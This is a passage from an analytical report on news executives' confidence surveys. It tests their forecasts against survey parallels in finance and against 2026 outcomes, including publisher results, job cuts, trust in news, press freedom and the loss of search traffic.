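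The sample would have to be very skewed to fully explain how highly leaders rated their own climate coverage. If a third of all newsrooms covered climate change well and 65% of those in the survey did, good newsrooms would have been nearly four times as likely to take part as the rest. Leaders therefore probably overrate their own coverage to some extent. For the 2026 result on business prospects, a ratio of 1.7 or less could be enough.

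Editors may also have had different ideas of what good coverage is. A newspaper that has hired scientists as reporters may value accuracy above all, while a broadcaster may care more about keeping a mass audience's attention. Each could meet its own standard and still rate the other poorly. Researchers could test this by having climate scientists and ordinary readers score articles without knowing who published them, then comparing those scores with the editors' ratings.

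### Similar surveys outside the media

American finance chiefs also feel better about their own firms than about the wider economy. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business surveys them every quarter with two regional branches of the US central bank. In February and March 2026, 473 respondents rated their optimism from 0 to 100, averaging 70.2 for their own company and 61.7 for the American economy, according to the school's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). PYMNTS's *Richmond Fed Finds CFOs Trust Own Firm's Prospects Over US Economy* reports that by the second quarter optimism about the economy had slipped to 60.6, while optimism about their own firms had risen.

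The gap is much harder to find in the same people's numerical forecasts. The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) gives their average expectations for their own firms and for the economy. Subtracting a firm's expected price rises from its expected revenue growth gives a rough figure for real growth to compare with the GDP forecast.

| Average forecast | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
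|---|---|---|
| Own revenue growth in 2026 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| Own price rises in 2026 | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Own real growth (the difference) | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Real growth of the US economy over the next four quarters | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The match is partly luck, since the forecasts cover slightly different periods and a firm's revenue isn't the same as its contribution to GDP. But finance chiefs evidently did not expect their companies to grow much faster than the economy. They may rate their own firm higher because they know it better or feel loyal to it, then set that feeling aside when they make a numerical forecast. Media executives might do the same, but the Reuters Institute asked them only how confident they were.

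A larger survey of chief executives suggests the opposite. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) reports on a survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories, conducted between 30 September and 10 November 2025, shortly before the Reuters Institute's survey. Only 30% were very or extremely confident that their own company's revenue would grow over the next year. Yet 61% expected global economic growth to improve, according to Business Forum's *Only 30% of CEOs confident in revenue growth for 2026* (2026).

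The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 30% includes only those who answered "very confident", while the 61% could include anyone who expected even a slight improvement in the world economy. With a different cut-off, the gap might shrink or reverse.

The trends are more informative, because they don't depend on where the cut-off is. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of chief executives confident about their own revenue fell from 38% to 30%, while the share expecting better global growth rose from 58% to 61%. PwC's *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026) notes that chief executives in many countries had become less confident about their local economy, and lists industry downturns and threats such as cyberattacks as further reasons for the fall in revenue confidence.

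That result would be surprising if chief executives always had to sound hopeful about their own companies, or if only optimists got the job. PwC also found that the share of chief executives in all industries who were confident about their own revenue fell by 26 points between 2022 and 2026, from 56% to 30%. Media leaders' confidence in their own firms fell by 22 points over the same period, so much of that fall may have had little to do with news.

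### What would show overplacement

To test whether media leaders overrate their firms, a researcher would have to compare each executive's forecast with the company's later results. Executives would need to forecast figures such as revenue growth for both their own company and the industry. A skewed sample would then matter less, because the researcher would compare each company with its own forecast rather than with an average firm.

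Both forecasts are necessary because an executive can expect too much in general without overrating their own firm relative to others. A forum post, *Bayesian overconfidence*, quotes a paper in which Healy and Moore separate overplacement, which is overrating oneself relative to others, from overestimation, which is thinking one's own performance better than it is. Suppose an executive expects the company to grow by 5% and the industry to shrink by 2%. If the company stands still and the industry shrinks by 7%, the executive was too hopeful about both by five percentage points, perhaps because of an unexpected recession. If the company stands still and the industry shrinks by 2% as expected, the executive overrated only the company.

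One such case proves nothing, since any company can have bad luck. But if executives' forecasts were too high on average, year after year, for their own firms but not for the industry, overplacement would be the natural explanation. The researcher would have to include companies that closed and executives who lost their jobs. Leaving them out would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, for the same reason that the columnist expects pessimists to be scarce.

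Researchers can feasibly follow the same people over time. Cooper and colleagues planned to track their business owners for two more years, and PwC (2026) questioned 351 of its chief executives again about eight months after the main survey. The share of this group who were confident about their firms' revenue over the next 12 months had risen from 39% to 42%. The 39% was already well above the 30% in the full survey. PwC weights the full results by the size of each country's economy, which may explain some of that gap, but hopeful executives may also have been more willing to answer again.

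The closest thing to such a test for news publishers compares WAN-IFRA's revenue forecasts with the industry's results, but it lacks results for the respondents' own companies. Many publishers are listed companies that report their revenue, so the Reuters Institute could run the test on part of its sample by asking for a revenue forecast and keeping a confidential record of who gave it. Comparing those forecasts with the companies' internal budgets would also show whether executives believe their survey answers.

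## How firms and journalism fared in 2026

In 2026 the New York Times grew strongly, publishers that depended on print and advertising lost revenue, and several well-known newsrooms made large cuts. Press freedom and public trust in news were both at record lows in new measurements. By early December, large listed companies had reported results for at least the first half of the year, and some for the first nine months.

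The company results below can test Newman's main explanation, that publishers with paying readers and strong direct traffic had better prospects than those relying on advertising and print. They can't show how many of the roughly 148 confident executives were right about their own firms, because these companies may not have taken part in the survey and the Reuters Institute never tied "confident" to a measurable result such as higher revenue or a profit. An executive who expected a small loss and got one might feel that the confidence was justified.

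The table compares three companies' latest results with the same period of 2025. Adjusted profit leaves out costs that a company treats as exceptional, such as restructuring, while statutory profit includes them.

| Company and period | Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, third quarter | Digital subscription revenue | $367.4m | $421.3m |
| New York Times, third quarter | Net profit | $81.7m | $97.4m |
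| Reach, first half | Revenue | £256.0m | £232.9m |
| Reach, first half | Adjusted operating profit | £44.8m | £43.0m |
| Reach, first half | Statutory operating result | £29.7m profit | £43.5m loss |
| ITV, first nine months | Revenue | £2.80bn | £2.76bn |

### Subscription publishers

Katz (2026), in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*, reports that the company's third-quarter revenue was $768.5 million, slightly above the $766.9 million analysts had forecast. Net profit was 19% higher than the figure in RTTNews' *The New York Times Co. Q3 Profit Rises On Revenue Growth* (2025). Digital subscription revenue rose by 14.6%, close to the 14% that TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time* reports for the third quarter of 2025.

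The New York Times's prospects had looked less certain in August, when its shares fell 7.5% after it warned that subscription revenue would slow (Katz, 2026). According to PPC Land (2026), the Times gained 450,000 digital subscribers in the last quarter of 2025, but only 310,000 and 280,000 in the next two quarters. It gained 420,000 in the third quarter of 2026, still fewer than the 460,000 it had gained a year earlier.

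The New York Times gained 1.46 million digital subscribers over those four quarters, an increase of about 12%. Digital subscription revenue grew by 14.6%, so most of that growth came from additional subscribers rather than higher prices. Owen (2026), in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*, puts the total at 13.76 million, of whom 540,000 take the printed paper. To reach 15 million by the end of 2027, the company needs about 250,000 more each quarter, fewer than it has gained in any quarter since mid-2025.

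AI affected the Times too. Owen notes that Wirecutter, its product-review site, was losing search traffic and looking for other sources of income, although its commissions rose in the third quarter. One investor asked whether subscribers would soon use AI agents to haggle over prices. Chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien said the company had seen no effect so far and could block such tools.

The Washington Post planned deep cuts despite its famous name and subscription business. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in February, less than two months after the executives' survey closed, the Post proposed cutting hundreds of jobs, a third of its staff. Five years earlier, it planned to expand its newsroom to more than 1,000 people. Both the Post and the Times sell digital subscriptions across the United States, so the type of business can't explain why the Times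 was growing while the Post was cutting jobs.

A company can cut staff while it is still growing. The Wall Street Journal also laid people off in the first half of 2026, but revenue at its owner, News Corp, was still rising in November. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* lists News Corp, the Times, the magazine publisher People Inc. and Reuters as large publishers that were growing. All four expected growth to slow as traffic fell and advertisers became more demanding.

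### Reach and the loss of Google traffic

Reach, the largest commercial news publisher in the UK and Ireland, owns the Mirror, the Express and dozens of local titles. Its websites rely mainly on advertising, but printed newspaper sales still supply 58% of the company's revenue. Reach (2026) reported that page views fell by 40% in the first half of the year, mainly because Google sent fewer visitors.

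Digital revenue fell much less, by 11%. Even the part that Reach describes as sensitive to volume fell by only 16%. Many of the lost page views were probably worth little, and Reach also earned more from video. But the year-on-year decline in digital revenue grew from 8% in the first quarter to 14.5% in the second.

Reach lost more revenue to the decline of print than to Google. Its revenue fell by £23 million, with about £16 million of that from print and £7 million from digital. It sold 22% fewer newspapers, but circulation revenue fell by only 6.6%, so it earned about 20% more per copy. Raising prices has helped so far, but it will bring in less as the number of buyers shrinks.

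Reach protected its profit by cutting costs by 10%. It had done the same in 2025, when revenue fell by 3.7% but adjusted profit rose by 2.4% to £104.7 million (Tobitt, 2026, *Plunging Google Discover traffic hits Reach digital revenue*). Analysts expected an adjusted profit of £95.9 million for 2026, according to Reach's *Q1 Trading update for the 3-month period to 31 March 2026* (2026). That would be 8% less than in 2025, and in July the company said it was still on track to meet the forecast.

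Reach's share price fell 19% on the day of its half-year results, leaving it 42% lower than a year earlier, according to Holloway (2026) in *Reach plc share price slumps to 52-week low after Google traffic collapse*. The company also halved its interim dividend and made a statutory loss, partly because it wrote off £36 million when it closed two print sites.

In 2026, Reach was meeting its profit forecast, but its revenue was falling faster than in 2025 and its shares had lost much of their value. If a Reach executive had told the Institute in December 2025 that they were confident, it would be hard to judge whether they were right. A researcher would have to choose a measure before looking at the results, because the year could count as a success or a failure depending on the measure.

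Reach is trying to rely less on passing visitors. By August it had 50,000 paying digital subscribers across 19 titles, less than nine months after it began rolling out subscriptions (Tobitt (2026), in *Reach hits 50,000 paid subscribers in under nine months*). That is a quick start, but it averages only about 2,600 subscribers per title, and the New York Times gained more than eight times Reach's total in a single quarter.

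In September, Reach announced plans to cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60, mostly to support subscriptions, longer videos and journalism that builds loyalty. It also planned to close three local websites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo. *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the company will now judge its journalism mainly by how long readers actively spend with it, after years of prioritising page views.

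### Local newspapers

Reach's direct digital revenue, which depends less on page views, fell by almost 4%. It would have risen by 6% without the company's local business, which did worse than the rest.

The US newspaper chain McClatchy made some of the year's deepest local cuts. Noveck (2026), in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, reports that in September McClatchy laid off more than 90 NewsGuild members at 17 publications, about 30% of its staff in the union. The Miami Herald lost 32 positions, including all the writers at its Spanish-language sister paper, El Nuevo Herald. The union said the Charlotte Observer had lost its only two investigative reporters, and that Tacoma, Washington, no longer had a reporter dedicated to city hall, county government or local schools.

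McClatchy is privately owned, so outsiders know less about its profits than about its layoffs, but the company explained its reasoning in an internal memo. For five years, it had kept up its spending on local reporters because it believed this would strengthen its business and its relationship with subscribers. It then measured the results and concluded, "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment."

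The memo is a warning for the many executives who planned to compete through original reporting. McClatchy had tried something similar and found that too few people would pay for it. A company explaining layoffs has reason to blame demand rather than its own management, and nobody outside McClatchy can check its measurements. Still, local papers are at a disadvantage, because an investigation may cost the Charlotte Observer as much as it would a national newspaper but is likely to attract far fewer subscribers.

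USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, also laid off staff in September without disclosing how many. A senior manager told employees that the company's challenges were "not temporary".

### Broadcasters

ITV, Britain's largest commercial broadcaster, started 2026 well but had a bad autumn. Its revenue fell only 1% in the first nine months, according to Telecompaper's *ITV plans additional cost savings in Q4 on lower ad revenue* (2026). ITV (2026) reported that digital revenue grew by 7% and viewers spent 29% more time streaming its programmes, helped by the football World Cup.

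Advertising revenue was also down 1% over the nine months. It fell by 8% in the third quarter, so it must have risen in the first half. ITV expected a further fall of between 5% and 10% in the last quarter. *ITV cuts £30m of Q4 spending* (Rijo, 2026) reports that analysts had predicted a fall of 1.8%. An executive's confidence in a company like ITV would have seemed justified in June but too optimistic by November.

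ITV blamed the weak economy, competition from global streaming services and new British restrictions on advertising unhealthy food. None of these has much to do with journalism, and ITV earns most of its money from entertainment, so its results are better evidence about the risks of depending on advertising than about demand for news. ITV has agreed to sell its television channels and streaming service to Sky, but does not expect to complete the deal until the second half of 2027.

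Broadcasters with large news operations also announced cuts. The BBC told staff that it planned to cut about 2,000 jobs, or one in ten. CBS News announced about 66 layoffs, or 6% of its staff, and the closure of CBS News Radio. The BBC's cuts are in line with the low confidence that public broadcasters reported in the 2020 survey.

### Job losses across the industry

Press Gazette counted at least 3,434 journalism job cuts in Britain and the United States in 2025. There is no full-year count for 2026 yet. The BBC's planned cuts alone equal more than half of the 2025 total, but many of those jobs may be outside journalism. The Associated Press reduced its editorial staff by 60, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution planned to cut about 50 jobs, or 15% of its staff.

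Press Gazette counted about 6,000 job cuts in 2023 and at least 3,875 in 2024. The number fell each year while executives' confidence in journalism was also falling, so the earlier totals don't suggest that layoffs explain the drop in confidence. The counts are rough because they include only cuts that become public and don't subtract new jobs, such as the 60 that Reach plans to create.

### Trust and news habits

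Trust in news fell to its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. In the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 37% of people across 48 countries and territories said they trusted most news most of the time, after three years at 40%. Trust fell in 29 of the 48, including the United States, where it dropped five points to 25%.

Trust in the news organisations people knew best held up better than trust in news overall. In the five countries where overall trust fell most, no individual organisation's rating fell nearly as far. The Institute attributes part of the decline to politics and to wider distrust of institutions. It also notes that people now get more of their news from social media and AI chatbots, which they trust less than traditional news media. An executive could therefore be right that the public was losing trust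 in journalism while their own company's reputation had barely changed.

For the first time, more people used social media and video networks for news than used publishers' websites and apps, though the networks did not take the lead through steady growth. The table combines the Institute's results with comparisons from Press Gazette (2026).

| Where people get news | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
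| Television | 64% | 54% | 52% |
| Publishers' websites and apps | 63% | 53% | 51% |
| Social media and video networks | 56% | 51% | 54% |

Fewer people used social networks for news in 2026 than in 2021, but the networks moved ahead of television and publishers' sites because those lost far more users. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had said it would show people more news, which may explain some of the networks' three-point gain in the latest year.

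The change is more clearly bad for publishers than for journalism. Many people who see news on YouTube or Facebook are watching or reading the work of established newsrooms. The publisher still reaches them but has less chance of selling them a subscription.

The share of people paying for online news stayed at 17% in the 20 countries where the Institute tracks it. The New York Times was growing quickly at the same time, so it was probably gaining a disproportionate share of the money readers spend. The share of people paying isn't fully comparable with the Times' growth, because one person can have several subscriptions. But with that share flat, it's unlikely that most publishers could grow as the Times did.

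The report also found that people with a strong interest in news are about as engaged and as willing to pay for it as before, although their share of respondents fell from 29% in 2021 to 22%. The share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news was almost unchanged at 42%.

These results test the executives' forecasts less well than the report's date suggests. The Institute published the report in June 2026 but was surveying people in January, only weeks after the executives answered. Most of the fall in trust since the previous report must therefore have happened in 2025. The fall shows that executives had good reason to worry about journalism's position at the time, but not that they predicted the year ahead correctly. A survey of the public in early 2027 would measure what happened in 2026 much better.

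### Press freedom

The 2026 World Press Freedom Index has the same problem with timing. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) scores 180 countries and territories each year on political, economic, legal, social and security conditions for journalists. Many of the events that lowered the 2026 scores, such as the murders of journalists in Ecuador and Peru, took place in 2025.

RSF (2026) found that the average score in its press freedom index was the lowest in the index's 25-year history. For the first time, it rated conditions as "difficult" or "very serious" in more than half of countries (52.2%), compared with 13.7% in 2002. Legal conditions worsened most, with lower scores in 110 of the 180 countries. Governments increasingly used national security laws against reporters, and powerful people brought lawsuits to silence them.

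The United States fell seven places to 64th, which RSF attributed partly to Donald Trump's repeated attacks on the press and deep job cuts at the agency that runs Voice of America. Attacks by politicians had been one of the executives' three main worries, and the index supports that concern. But a country's rank also depends on how other countries do, and the global average counts small and large countries equally. Most of the survey's respondents worked in Europe or the United States, so the record low global average may not describe what they saw at home.

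### Search traffic in 2026

Reach shows most clearly how quickly search traffic could fall in 2026. Holloway reports that Reach's visits from Google were 55% lower in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2025. The executives had expected to lose an average of 43% of their search traffic over three years.

The comparison is less alarming than it looks, for three reasons. Part of Reach's loss came in the second half of 2025, before the executives made their forecasts. Google referrals may also include visits from Discover, which had already fallen by almost half at Reach in late 2025. Reach also publishes a lot of celebrity and practical content, which is more exposed to AI summaries than hard news is.

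The Digital News Report found a smaller change in people's habits. The share who named search as their main way of reaching online news fell by three points among people under 35 and was unchanged among older people. This doesn't contradict Reach's figures, because people can search for news as often as before but click on fewer links. The fall of a third that Chartbeat reported covers the year to November 2025, so we can't use it to check a forecast for 2026.

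Even complete traffic figures for 2026 would be little help in judging a three-year forecast. A publisher might lose half its search visits in the first year and almost none afterwards, if Google had by then added AI summaries to most suitable searches. Another might lose 10% in 2026 and far more once Google began to summarise hard news. Even if Reach's Google traffic stayed at its current level, the loss would exceed the executives' average forecast. If it fell by 55% again in each of the next two years, only about 9% of the original visits would remain.

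The Institute could test the forecasts much more directly in a future survey by asking executives whether the past year went better or worse for their company than they expected, and how much its revenue and search traffic changed. If the survey again ran late in the year, most executives would already know roughly how the year had turned out.
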